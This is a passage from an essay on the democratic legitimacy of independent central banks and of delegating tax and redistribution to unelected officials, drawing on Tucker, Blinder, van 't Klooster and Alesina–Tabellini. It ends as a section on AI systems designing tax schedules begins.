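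This plan is more careful than simply putting the president in charge, and its division of tasks answers a real objection to the present system. Officials who decide which industries get credit have a weaker claim to protection than officials who set one interest rate for everyone. Katz and Miran also saw a significant chance that the Supreme Court would let a president dismiss the whole board, in which case, they argued, only independent regional banks could stop the White House from taking control. The Cook ruling makes such a decision less likely, but Slaughter's case shows that their worry was reasonable.

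Their diagnosis is less convincing. Central banks with different rules for appointment and dismissal made similar forecasting errors after 2021, so the Federal Reserve's governance is unlikely to be the main cause. State governors also face elections and would often welcome cheaper credit. Spreading power among them would guard against one president's demands, but not against a preference for low rates that most politicians share.

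The order of reform matters too. Katz and Miran accept that Congress could adopt their plan in pieces, though they say the full benefits require all of it. Making governors removable at will would take a short amendment, while rebuilding the regional banks would be a large and contentious project. If Congress only made governors removable, the president would gain control of the board without stronger regional banks as a counterweight. Miran's own career shows how easily parts of the plan can be separated. The plan would ban moves between the White House and the Federal Reserve, but in September 2025 he joined the board while on leave from a White House post.

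### What it costs to attack a central bank

The history on which the Supreme Court relied also shows that protecting a central bank's directors from the president may not protect the bank itself. The Second Bank's charter protected most of its directors, but the charter had an expiry date. When Congress voted to extend it in 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, accused the bank of making "the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and easily won re-election. The United States then had no central bank for more than seventy years.

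The Federal Reserve's charter does not expire in this way, but only an ordinary statute protects its independence. Congress could define cause more strictly or let presidents dismiss governors at will. Warsh acknowledged this when a member of Congress asked in July whether he worked for Trump. "Our independence came from you," he replied, according to IANS's *I'd continue to do my job* (2026). The treaty that protects the European Central Bank is much harder to change.

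Legal independence therefore lasts only while politicians find it difficult or politically damaging to attack. The law creates some of the obstacles by forcing them to win votes in a legislature or defend their reasons in court. Investors, voters and officials who are willing to fight create the rest. These obstacles were too weak to save three governors in Turkey, but in the United States they have kept Cook in office for more than fifteen months after Trump announced her dismissal.

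An attempt to dismiss a governor can also influence policy without removing anyone. The Supreme Court observed that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, governors would know this and it would affect their votes. Cook has had to defend herself in three courts over documents she signed before she took the job. A colleague less willing to go to court might resign, or might vote for a lower rate and justify it on other grounds.

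## When a democracy may delegate to unelected experts

In Rebecca Slaughter's case, the Supreme Court reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to an elected president, because otherwise voters have nobody to hold responsible. The economist Paul Samuelson made much the same complaint about the Federal Reserve in 1964, when he told Congress that American life had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion" (quoted in van 't Klooster).

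### Samuelson's principle

Samuelson was testifying at hearings on the Federal Reserve's first fifty years. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman with six bills to change the institution, chaired them. According to the House Committee on Banking and Currency's *The Federal Reserve System After Fifty Years* (1964), the 50 witnesses included every Federal Reserve governor and regional bank president. Milton Friedman also testified against independence, but he wanted to bind the central bank to his rule for money growth. The subcommittee's Democrats suggested instead that the president publish guidelines for the money supply and that the Federal Reserve be required to explain any departure in writing.

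Friedman also complained about the Federal Reserve's annual reports, having read every one since 1913, as van ’t Klooster (2025) recounts in *Central Banks*. The reports described monetary policy as a powerful tool in skilful hands in good years, and as one limited tool among many in depressions.

Van 't Klooster generalizes Samuelson's remark into "Samuelson's principle", which holds that elected governments must be able to hold unelected experts to account and, in the end, reverse their decisions. He rejects it for three reasons. First, there are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and a strict ban on delegating them would also rule out competition authorities, environmental commissions and an army that decides how to fight. Second, politicians who lack the time or knowledge to decide well may sensibly want somebody else to do it. The third reason, which he considers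 decisive, is that whether to delegate is itself a political question, so a ban would stop voters and their representatives from choosing an independent central bank.

The first two reasons show that unelected people have to make some political choices, but a minister can let officials choose and still overrule them. Generals decide how to fight, for example, but President Truman could still dismiss General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Only the third reason defends a central bank that the government cannot instruct.

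One difficulty with that reason is that later voters also live under the central bank's independence, though they did not choose it. If a later majority can repeal the central bank's law, the bank does not answer only to itself, and Samuelson's objection loses most of its force. But a promise of low inflation is believable partly because repeal is slow and difficult. Making repeal harder therefore strengthens the commitment but weakens the claim that today's voters consent to it.

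### Weighing control against quality

Van 't Klooster assumes that economic policy belongs to elected governments unless they have a good argument for delegating it. Elections authorise a government to act when citizens disagree, parties bring in information from many parts of society, and the next election forces ministers to consider voters' interests. A government that wants to delegate monetary policy has to weigh its economic sovereignty against the quality of the policy.

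Economic sovereignty is the government's power to carry out its own economic aims. The government should ask which policies it could no longer pursue if the central bank were independent, and which of those it would have wanted to pursue. It also has to say what good monetary policy is and why an independent bank would be better at it, and it may count openness and careful argument as well as results. Van 't Klooster offers no formula for weighing sovereignty against the quality of monetary policy. The government makes that judgment and owes voters a justification based on plausible facts and reasonable moral beliefs. Protecting the financial industry from inflation at workers' expense would not be an acceptable justification, although some critics suspect that motive.

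Before 2008, the benefits of delegating monetary policy to independent central banks appeared to outweigh the drawbacks. Interest rates were a blunt tool with no clear pattern of winners and losers, and few people objected to stable prices, so a government seemed to lose little by giving up control over rates. In return, it got patient officials who understood the subject and had a clear standard to meet.

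Van 't Klooster argues that the financial crisis changed both sides of this calculation. Central banks now have tools that can target particular countries, companies or citizens, so a government that delegates to them gives up far more control. By 2018, the Bank of Japan had become one of the ten largest shareholders in 40% of the companies on Japan's stock market. Central bankers also trained for a narrower job than the one they now do, and they tend to defend new policies by showing that they are legal rather than explaining why they are a good idea. He concludes that governments can no longer justify the present arrangements and need to rethink central banks' mandates.

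Van 't Klooster questioned price stability as a goal in 2020, after the European Central Bank had struggled for years to raise inflation to 2%. Those doubts have dated, because inflation then surged and central banks went back to raising interest rates. His point about sovereignty has held up better, because central banks can still buy bonds and shares in the next slump.

The economist Larry Summers put a similar doubt to Paul Tucker in 2017, when too little inflation was the main problem. Tucker answers that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus economies needed after 2008. Low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and if a government had controlled the money supply, investors would have suspected it of planning to inflate away its debts.

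Tucker adds a constitutional argument that applies whether inflation is high or low. A government that can create money can tax people through inflation without asking the legislature, so keeping that power away from ministers protects the legislature's control over taxation. Monnet makes the related argument that ministers who controlled money creation could use it to win elections, by funding popular projects or making credit cheap for the voters they needed.

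### Blinder's five conditions

Blinder names five conditions that reconcile an independent central bank with democracy. The legislature must have chosen to delegate the power, and it can take it back. Elected politicians must set the basic goals, so the Federal Reserve may not abandon full employment or stable prices for goals it prefers. Politicians must also appoint the top officials. The bank owes the public honesty, some openness and a high degree of accountability. Elected politicians must be able to reverse the bank's decisions, but only in extreme circumstances.

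The last condition is the hardest to apply. Blinder writes that authority can be retrieved in the United States through an act of Congress or by removing a governor for good cause, and that nobody had used either method as of 1997. The dispute over Lisa Cook shows that a president who simply wants lower interest rates may also try to use removal for cause. Whether politicians keep this power for extreme circumstances depends on the courts.

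A legislature can also use Blinder's conditions to decide how to delegate, but not what to delegate. Blinder himself pointed out that an independent tax authority could satisfy all five. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker calls that suggestion tantalising but warns that governments have trouble keeping promises in almost every area of policy. If a commitment problem were reason enough to delegate, it could justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies.

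### Tucker's test for whether to delegate

Tucker's principles apply to independent agencies, by which he means public bodies insulated from the day-to-day politics of both the executive and the legislature. Their officials control their own instruments, have secure jobs, and do not depend on the legislature for a budget every year. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the full set from his book. A legislature should create such an agency only after wide public debate, and only if it meets seven criteria:

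1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. The public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major cost to society.
3. The government has trouble making a believable commitment to a settled policy.
4. People have good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and there are experts outside the agency who understand them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power.
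6. The legislature's committees can oversee the agency's performance and, separately, judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can give the agency's officials enough prestige to tie them to the goal.

In lectures on the book, Tucker reduces these criteria to three: settled preferences, a commitment problem, and no big choices about distribution or values. Environmental policy fails the first because people disagree about its purpose, whereas nobody campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises. Tax and social security fail the third.

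People who all dislike inflation can still disagree about λ, the weight to put on output relative to inflation. The public can therefore support a central bank's goal but disagree about how fast the bank should reach it.

The seventh criterion is about what is supposed to keep officials loyal. Politicians compete for immediate popularity, while officials with secure jobs care more about their professional reputations. If the public honours officials who achieve the goal, the wish for esteem motivates them as the penalty does in Walsh's contract. The goal must be clear, because otherwise nobody could tell who deserved the honour.

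### Why expertise is not enough

The seven criteria do not include the difficulty of the subject. Tucker accepts that an agency needs expertise, but denies that expertise can justify protecting it from politicians. A body of experts could publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister, who would have to explain any departure from it. Britain's Chancellor already had the Bank of England's advice before it became independent in 1997. Independence added a reason to believe that expert judgment would prevail in an election year.

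By Tucker's reasoning, even an agency that was right far more often than politicians would be entitled only to advise them, unless elected governments also had a promise they could not keep on their own. Blinder comes close to agreeing, since he considers technical difficulty the least important of his three reasons for central bank independence.

Van 't Klooster objects that advisers often cannot pass on inconclusive evidence without their own values influencing the advice, so a minister who cannot assess the evidence may only appear to decide. This is a weakness in the advisory model, but it supports consulting several rival advisers at least as strongly as it supports insulating one of them. Experts whose values influence their advice will also bring those values to their decisions, and an insulated expert has no minister to object.

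### Tucker's rules for how to delegate

For tasks that meet the criteria, Tucker sets out five precepts for designing the agency, covering its purpose and powers, its procedures, its operating principles, its transparency, and emergencies.

The legislature should define the agency's purpose, powers and limits, and set it a goal that outsiders can monitor. If it sets several goals, it should rank them strictly, so that the agency pursues the second only as far as the first allows. The Federal Reserve's mandate would not meet this standard, because its goals are unranked. The agency must not create criminal offenses, impose ruinous fines or restrict people's freedom more than its goal requires. If politicians keep the power to override the agency, the law must say so, and they must use that power openly.

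A committee should make the decisions, with each member casting one vote after discussion. Members' terms should be long and staggered, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. Tucker prefers committee votes to a single decision-maker because votes spread power and show the public where the experts disagree. Members can also stop one another from pursuing their own goals instead of the legislature's.

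The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. Tucker cites central banks' handling of emergency lending before the 2008 crisis as an example of what to avoid. The agency should also publish enough information for legislators to judge both its performance and the design of the arrangement, including data that let outsiders check its forecasts afterwards.

In an emergency, only elected politicians may extend the agency's powers, and they have to make clear whether it will remain independent while using them. If the agency already has the legal power to do something that no legislator had imagined, it should consult elected politicians first, as Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done. But a central bank that asks finance ministers whether it should buy their own governments' bonds is consulting the people with the most to gain from the purchases.

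### What the criteria exclude: bank supervision

Supervisors check that commercial banks can survive losses. They can order banks to rely less on borrowing and more on shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The International Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, insist that supervisors be independent.

Bank supervision easily meets some of Tucker's criteria. Nobody wants a banking crisis, and governments have a commitment problem because easy credit pleases voters and donors during a boom. But the law typically gives supervisors vague goals, such as the Federal Reserve's duty to ensure the "safety and soundness" of banking groups. Supervisors also insist that they cannot publish what they know about a particular bank, so legislators cannot hold them to account until the bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent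 with democratic values.

The 1964 report of the House Committee on Banking and Currency included a proposal to move supervision out of the Federal Reserve so that its board could concentrate on monetary policy. Tucker would keep supervisors independent but hold them to the standard of resilience described earlier, which politicians would set. Money and Banking describes one way to quantify that standard, as a limit on the expected frequency of crises as bad as the one in 2008. Such a limit would be clear but slow to check, because a supervisor who aimed for one crisis every fifty years could be lucky or unlucky for an entire career. Legislators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how large a loss each bank could absorb.

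Tucker's precepts also limit how a supervisor may pursue a clear goal. He objects to general caps on mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes or home values, because supervisors could protect the financial system in ways that interfere less with people's freedom. This standard is demanding because, according to Monnet, the councils that governments set up after the crisis to protect financial stability mostly regulate housing credit.

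Better-drafted laws could bring bank supervision within Tucker's principles, but probably not the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates how American lenders treat their customers. When Tucker wrote, the bureau had a single director, a budget that Congress did not control, and vague, conflicting goals. Money and Banking adds that consumer protection is intensely political, so a more precise law would not create the settled preferences that Tucker's principles require.

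### Did governments ever make the case?

Van 't Klooster and Tucker both want governments to delegate for good reasons that they have explained to the public. McNamara (2002) doubts that governments had such reasons for making central banks independent. She argues that they had weak evidence that inflation was a serious problem or that independence would solve it, and that they copied an organisational model from one another. In her account, an independent central bank gave political leaders legitimacy in uncertain times. It seemed efficient and democratically acceptable because a shared culture had defined it that way.

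A government can adopt a good institution for a poor reason, and later studies of central bank reform give stronger evidence of an effect on inflation than was available in 2002. Even as a symbol, independence can help a government borrow more cheaply, because, as Tucker notes, investors charge less interest when they trust a government not to inflate. This may help explain why a Labour government gave up control of interest rates in 1997. But McNamara's account undermines the idea that voters gave informed consent. If governments delegated because respectable countries did, they never weighed sovereignty against quality, and probably never held the wide debate that Tucker asks for.

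In his 2025 chapter, van ’t Klooster criticises Tucker for treating central banking as ordinary bureaucratic work, in which politicians choose the goals and officials find the means. He argues that central bankers make political choices at every stage, so a rule against delegating such choices only hides that unelected officials already make them. He would prefer to admit this and let legislatures decide how much discretion to give.

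Tucker and van 't Klooster are closer than this criticism implies, because Tucker also rejects a neat division between politics and administration and thinks that only politics can settle what counts as political. But when a legislature finds that officials are making a big choice about values, Tucker would have it take the choice back, while van 't Klooster would allow it to delegate the choice knowingly.

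Central banks may also follow the lead of elected politicians without being instructed to. A few days after Joe Biden won the presidency, the Federal Reserve announced that it would join an international network of central banks on climate change. Van 't Klooster doubts that such responsiveness can replace formal authorisation.

Monnet thinks no mandate can settle these questions in advance, just as no insurance contract can list every possible disaster. A legislature can write a rule so exact that the central bank has almost no decisions to make, or a goal so abstract that it covers nearly anything. Monnet observes that the law usually sets an abstract goal, while people expect the bank to behave as if it were following an exact rule. He concludes that a central bank's legitimacy has to come from continuing debate as well as from the original delegation.

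Under his proposal for a European Credit Council, the European Central Bank would keep the final decision on interest rates, lending and bond purchases, but it would no longer interpret its mandate alone. He argues that existing hearings are not enough because they mostly review decisions the bank has already made. The European Parliament's most thorough criticism of the bank, over its role in rescuing indebted countries, came too late.

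It is difficult to decide how much power to give the council. If the bank can ignore the council's advice, the council may add little to existing hearings. If the bank has to follow the advice, politicians regain influence over interest rates, along with the temptation that independence was meant to remove. Monnet replies that deliberation is compatible with commitment, because central banks can follow an explicit long-term plan, such as one to support green investment. This is a good answer for choices that a parliament can debate in advance, but it helps less after a sudden oil shock, when the bank may have to choose between controlling inflation and protecting jobs before parliament has debated the choice.

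## Why tax and redistribution stayed with elected politicians

As vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and for some time afterwards, Blinder often defended its independence by arguing that monetary policy is technical and requires patience, since its costs come before its benefits. He eventually noticed that much the same is true of taxes. A tax reform can take years to have its full effect, and households and businesses must rearrange their finances in the meantime, so even a good reform may leave people worse off at first.

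Setting taxes involves value judgements, as setting interest rates does. A legislator deciding whether to cut the tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets) must weigh any extra investment against the benefit to the wealthy. Yet Congress delegated decisions about interest rates while keeping control of taxes. This difference led Blinder first to doubt the case for an independent central bank, and then to ask whether Congress should delegate part of tax policy too.

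### Blinder's independent tax authority

Blinder outlined an authority run by presidential appointees with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court's decision in Rebecca Slaughter's case would probably rule out that protection today. Most of the authority's staff would come from the tax specialists who already serve the Treasury and Congress. Congress would decide whether to tax income, consumption or something else, whether to encourage activities such as saving or owning a home, and how to divide the tax burden between rich and poor. The authority would then work out the rules. Congress could either give it limited powers to make policy itself or have it design a complete package for a single yes-or-no vote.

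The authority would have to explain its reasoning in detail and open its supporting material to the public, which the Federal Reserve did not have to do. Blinder also expected the arrangement to make politicians more accountable on the big questions about taxes. Congress answers these questions only implicitly, through a mass of provisions that do not add up to a consistent view, but its members would have to take a position in order to instruct an authority.

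Congress had already limited itself in this way when closing military bases. Its members could not agree on which bases to close, so they let a nonpartisan commission draw up a list and voted on the list as a whole. Blinder concluded that legislators may be glad to give up power over decisions about who gets hurt.

Blinder conceded one important difference between taxes and interest rates. People usually think of an interest rate as affecting the whole economy, while the details of the tax code benefit or harm identifiable groups. Lobbying does the most damage when the winners are easy to identify, which favours leaving the details to unelected officials. But such decisions also depend most heavily on a judgement about who ought to win, which is a reason to keep them with politicians. Blinder called this "a genuine dilemma". Voters could in principle choose which taxes to use for redistribution,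 leave those to politicians and delegate the rest, but he thought this "altogether too rational" to happen.

### What officials and politicians work for

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) analyses the choice between officials and politicians in terms of what each gains from doing the job well. In the model, officials are no more talented or public-spirited than politicians. Politicians want to win the next election, while officials want to look competent because this leads to better jobs, professional standing or a place in history. Economists call the officials' motives career concerns.

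The result of a policy, y, depends on the policymaker's effort, e, the policymaker's talent, h, and luck, u:

y = e + h + u.

Outsiders see only the result. Talent and luck are independent, with variances σₕ² and σᵤ², and policymakers choose their effort before they know their talent for the task. Effort brings disutility, C(e), and each extra unit adds more than the last.

When a result is better than expected, observers credit part of the surprise to talent and the rest to luck. The share they credit to talent is σₕ²/(σₕ² + σᵤ²), so the official works until one more unit of effort costs exactly that much:

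C′(e) = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σᵤ²).

Observers know that officials have this incentive and allow for it, so the extra effort does not mislead them about an official's talent. But an official who made less effort than they expect would look untalented.

Voters re-elect a politician who does at least as well as they would expect from an average replacement. Doing better than that gains the politician nothing, so effort is useful only if it might tip the result over the threshold. The politician's condition is

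C′(e) = 1 / √(2π(σₕ² + σᵤ²)).

The table shows both levels of effort when the variance of luck is 1 and effort costs ½e².

| Variance of talent | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

If talent varies widely, a good result is better evidence of talent, so the official has more reason to produce one. The politician has less reason to try, because the election depends more on things that effort cannot change. The levels in the table assume that a politician values winning office as much as an official values a unit of perceived talent, but the directions of the effects do not depend on this assumption.

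Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials are a better choice than politicians for difficult tasks, where nobody can be sure in advance that the policymaker has the necessary ability. A greater role for luck discourages both, so it is not a reason to prefer either. Officials also have an advantage in technical work, because their professional peers can judge it better than voters can.

By this standard, much of tax policy belongs with officials. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what a good result is, which is what people argue about in tax policy.

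### Dividing the cake

To study redistribution, Alesina and Tabellini treat the result as a cake to divide among three voters. A politician needs only two votes, so gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official's reputation depends on the size of the cake, not on how they divide it. A "fair" official follows instructions to divide it equally, while an "unfair" official has no such instructions and divides it arbitrarily.

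Suppose the cake has size 1 and a voter's satisfaction is the square root of their share, so each extra slice adds less than the one before. Before voters know who will get what, their expected satisfaction is 0.58 under the fair official, 0.47 under the politician, and 0.33 under an unfair official who gives the whole cake to one person. Voters who dislike risk should therefore prefer a fair official to a politician, but may prefer a politician to an unfair official.

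The case for delegating redistribution depends on whether a legislature can instruct officials to be fair and trust them to comply. Equal shares are the obvious answer for three identical voters, but real taxpayers differ in income, health and family size. Somebody has to decide how much each difference should matter before officials, or an AI system, can design a tax schedule. For this reason, Alesina and Tabellini thought an unfair official more plausible than a fair one in their 2004 working paper, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*. By 2007, evidence from India had made them more hopeful that officials would be fair.

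The working paper also explains why politicians may be better at compensating people who lose from a policy. An agency can build an excellent highway but may have no authority to arrange benefits for the people whose property is in the way. A politician who needs their votes has a reason to put together a package that satisfies them. Such bargains are hard to write into an agency's instructions because nobody knows in advance who will lose.

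Lobbying is a reason to give decisions to officials rather than politicians, at least in countries with effective courts. An interest group can legally help a politician by paying for a campaign, but it would have to bribe an official. This advantage disappears where officials often take bribes and get away with it.

In the published sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) conclude that politicians are preferable when society's preferences are uncertain, or when it is important to compensate losers or combine related policies. Officials are preferable when policy suffers from time inconsistency or short-term thinking, or when vested interests have a lot at stake. Tax policy has features from both lists. Governments are tempted to promise low taxes on investment and raise them once the factories are built, and lobbyists care intensely about the details. But tax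 reforms also create losers, and views about who should pay change between elections. The theory does not settle whether a democracy should delegate tax policy.

### Why politicians keep redistribution anyway

In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) model an incumbent politician who chooses which tasks to delegate. They find that the incumbent always keeps the task that involves redistribution.

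Voters who already receive half the cake expect only a third from a challenger, because they do not know whom the challenger would favour. The incumbent can therefore do a worse job and still be the better choice for a majority. For example, suppose that talent averages 2 with a variance of 1, the disutility of effort e is ½e², and luck plays no part. A politician with nothing to redistribute makes an effort of 0.40 and has a 50% chance of re-election, while one who divides the cake makes an effort of 0.30 and has a 78% chance.

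Even if every voter would prefer a fair official, voters cannot get one by voting out a politician who refuses to delegate, because they expect the challenger to refuse as well.

Politicians in the model are more willing to delegate risky tasks because cautious voters punish bad luck more than they reward good luck. If things go wrong, politicians can blame the official, as they often blame central banks. The model also fits Blinder's observation about military bases. Politicians have good reason to delegate base closures, which anger voters, and to keep control of tax breaks, which voters are grateful for.

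Legislatures do delegate some decisions that redistribute a great deal. Hines and Logue (2015), in *Delegating Tax*, point out that the US Congress lets an agency write environmental rules that affect wages, energy prices and the profits of whole industries. They suggest that Congress may have kept control of tax policy partly by historical accident. When the modern income tax began in 1913, there was no large expert agency to run it, and congressional committees got used to drafting the details. Members of those committees have since had good reason to protect their power to do favours.

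Historical accident may explain some of the American case, but it cannot explain why other democracies also kept tax rates with elected politicians. Alesina and Tabellini's account is more general, but they built it to explain a pattern that everyone could already see, so its fit is only modest evidence for it. It also works less well for policies that have a purpose besides redistribution, such as environmental rules.

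### Proposals to delegate part of tax policy

American tax law already leaves some important decisions to officials. One two-sentence section lets the Treasury decide how related companies divide their income for tax purposes, to stop them from moving profits to wherever taxes are lowest. The Treasury's regulations under it fill 184 pages of one reference book. But Congress has never let an agency set income tax rates. Hines and Logue cite a study by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, which found that federal tax laws from 1947 to 1992 gave agencies less discretion than laws in any of 53 other policy areas.

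Hines and Logue want Congress to consider delegating more, starting with the design of tax subsidies. When they wrote, companies could claim a credit of 20% of their research spending above a base amount. The base depended on a company's recent sales and the share of sales it had spent on research between 1984 and 1988. It was meant to exclude research that companies would have done anyway, but a formula tied to the 1980s is a crude way to identify that research. Congress could instead give the Treasury a budget and a goal, and let it test different designs.

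A more radical proposal would let the Treasury or the Federal Reserve adjust income tax rates during a recession. Congress might allow them to cut every rate by up to 10% for six to eighteen months. The cut would take effect at once, but Congress could reverse it. This would be faster than passing a tax law, and the Federal Reserve could coordinate the tax cut with its interest rate.

Cutting every tax rate by the same proportion benefits people in higher brackets more. At 2015 rates, a cut of one-tenth would have lowered the bottom rate from 10% to 9% and the top rate from 39.6% to about 35.6%. A person in the lowest bracket would have kept about 1% more of each additional dollar earned, and a person in the highest bracket nearly 7% more. Congress could choose a different formula, such as the same cash payment for everyone, but that would also be a choice about distribution. Once Congress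 had chosen the formula, the agency would control only the timing and size of the change.

In the 1990s, the Australian economist Nicholas Gruen proposed a similar independent body, which would move tax rates up and down together within narrow limits to steady the economy without reopening the argument over who should pay. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, took up the idea in 1999. Alesina and Tabellini describe the council's proposal as an independent agency that would set tax policy within limits imposed by the legislature. No Australian government adopted the idea.

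Hines and Logue's final proposal is a commission to rewrite the tax code, modeled on the one for military bases. If the president approved its plan, the plan would become law unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it. Earlier commissions had much less power. President George W. Bush appointed a panel in 2005 whose two plans never reached Congress, and Congress never voted on the report of the fiscal commission that President Barack Obama created in 2010. A committee of legislators set up in 2011 could not agree on a plan, even though failure would trigger $1.2 trillion in automatic spending cuts.

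Under any of these proposals, Congress could keep control of distribution by specifying how much of the total tax each income group must pay. This would answer much of the democratic objection to delegation, but not Blinder's point about identifiable winners, because two tax codes can take the same share from middle-income families while one favours homeowners and the other tenants. Congress could add housing, age and region to its instructions, as Hines and Logue allow, but each addition would leave the experts with less to decide.

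Hines and Logue thought the Supreme Court would accept such delegation, because it had not struck down a law for delegating too much since 1935. In a 2025 ruling that supports their view, the Court upheld a law that lets the communications regulator set the charges telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund, and refused to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other laws.

### Bodies that come close

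Several countries have given unelected bodies a role in budgets, wages or public spending. The most important difference between these bodies is whether their conclusions take effect if politicians do nothing.

| Body | Role | If politicians do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Budget Responsibility (Britain) | Forecasts and assesses | Taxes and spending do not change |
| Low Pay Commission (Britain) | Recommends | The minimum wage does not change |
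| Minimum Wage Commission (Germany) | Recommends | The minimum wage does not change |
| Fair Work Commission (Australia) | Decides | The new minimum wage takes effect |
| Finance Commission (India) | Recommends | The new revenue shares do not take effect |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board (United States) | Recommends, with automatic effect | The spending cuts would have taken effect |

Fiscal councils have the least formal power. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010, forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is likely to meet its targets, but it cannot change a tax. Alesina and Tabellini's 2004 paper explains how such a "watchdog" can still influence policy. If it exposes a hidden deficit, voters can judge the government's competence more accurately, and the government has less to gain from hiding the next one. In September 2022, British ministers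 announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office. Investors sold government bonds, partly because the forecast was missing, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks.

Minimum wages redistribute income between workers, employers and customers, and countries differ in how far they delegate setting them. Britain's Low Pay Commission, made up of employers, trade unionists and independent experts, recommends a rate, and ministers decide whether to accept it. Ministers have also set the commission's goal, such as a minimum wage of two-thirds of median earnings by 2024. Germany's government can accept or reject its commission's proposal but cannot change it. In 2022, however, the German parliament bypassed the commission and raised the minimum wage to €12 by law.

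Australia's Fair Work Commission is the clearest exception to the rule that elected politicians control redistribution. It sets the national minimum wage each year without a parliamentary vote. The law requires it to consider the economy, the needs of the low paid and several other matters, but does not specify how to weigh them. Officials therefore make an openly distributional choice under a vague mandate, although the choice does not involve public money.

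Alesina and Tabellini base their optimism about fair officials on India's Finance Commission. They describe it as in charge of distributing revenue among the states, but under India's constitution it only recommends how to do so. The national government usually accepts its main recommendations on sharing taxes. Stuti Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers were more consistent with the stated goals of equity than those of the Planning Commission, a more political body that also gave money to the states.

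This is encouraging evidence that officials can follow a standard of fairness, but they also had to choose much of that standard. For 2021 to 2026, the commission gave a weight of 45% to how far a state's income fell short of that of richer states, 15% to population, 15% to area and the rest to other criteria. A different commission could have defended different weights. The commission also divides money among a few dozen governments, which is much simpler than dividing a tax burden among millions of households.

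The United States passed the most far-reaching law to delegate such decisions. In 2010, Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Hines and Logue explain that, despite the board's name, its proposals would have become law automatically unless a supermajority in Congress rejected them. The law barred the board from rationing care or raising patients' charges, so most of the cuts would have fallen on doctors, hospitals and other providers. No president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished the board in 2018.

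Politicians do not always want to delegate painful decisions. Those who voted to abolish the board could please both patients and providers, while the benefit of lower spending was spread thinly among taxpayers. A legislature that wants such a body to last would probably have to set it up when few people expect to lose from its decisions.

### Do central banks redistribute too?

Economists agree that interest rates also redistribute income, which weakens the distinction between them and taxes. There is less agreement about whom lower rates help most, because lower rates, like bond buying, enrich people who own assets but also save jobs, and poorer workers are usually the first to lose work in a recession.

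Olivier Coibion and colleagues found in 2017 that unexpected increases in American interest rates between 1980 and 2008 made incomes and consumption more unequal. This suggests lower rates reduce inequality. Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues found the opposite in records covering Denmark's whole population from 1987 to 2014. When the interest rate fell by one percentage point, disposable income rose over the next two years by less than 0.5% for the poorest households and by more than 5% for the richest. Denmark ties its currency to a larger one, so its interest rate often changes for reasons unrelated to its own economy, which makes the effects easier to isolate. But Danish households have unusually large debts, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

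The evidence on bond buying is just as mixed. Miguel Ampudia and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that its purchases reduced income inequality, mainly by helping poorer people find work, and had little effect on wealth inequality. Philip Bunn and colleagues at the Bank of England found that British monetary policy after 2008 helped richer households far more in pounds, but that percentage gains were broadly similar. If a household with £10,000 and another with £1 million both gain 10%, the gap between them grows by £99,000, but the richer household is still 100 times as wealthy. People can therefore accept the same estimates and disagree about whether inequality increased.

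In 2019 Andrea Colciago and colleagues reviewed this research and found no clear answer on the distributional effects of either interest rates or bond purchases. This uncertainty makes it hard to accuse central bankers of deliberately favouring the rich, but also hard for them to claim that these effects are too small to matter.

### What a strict ban would require

In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, Dietsch (2019) uses these effects to challenge the idea that independent agencies must not make distributional trade-offs. If monetary policy now has significant effects on distribution, a government that took the ban seriously would have to end central bank independence. Dietsch thinks this would be a mistake, because independence makes monetary policy more credible, but he considers it just as bad to leave the distributional effects unchecked.

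A defender of the ban could reply that Tucker's criteria exclude only big choices about distribution, not every policy that affects it. A committee that raises interest rates to control inflation may not want to hurt debtors at all. This reply is reasonable when only one policy would achieve the goal. It fails when several policies would control inflation equally well but help different people, as when a central bank decides whose bonds to buy, because picking one is then a distributional choice whatever the officials intend.

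Dietsch would keep central banks independent and proposes three institutional arrangements to manage the tension. Van 't Klooster proposes weighted mandates, and Monnet a credit council, for the same purpose. Alternatively, the government could leave the central bank as it is and compensate the losers through taxes and benefits.

Compensation would preserve the division of labour between officials and politicians, and the central bank would not need to know anything about fairness. But the government would have to know who had lost and by how much, which economists still dispute. It would also have to want to compensate the losers. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, politicians would compensate only voters whose support they needed.

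## What AI systems that design economic rules have done so far

After a legislature decides how to divide the tax burden, someone still has to work out the tax schedule. Since about 2020, researchers have given this job to AI systems, and they have tested similar systems on setting interest rates. Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulations, the main exception being an online game with real players.

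### Two early experiments

The usual benchmark for an income tax is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write it as

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + ae),

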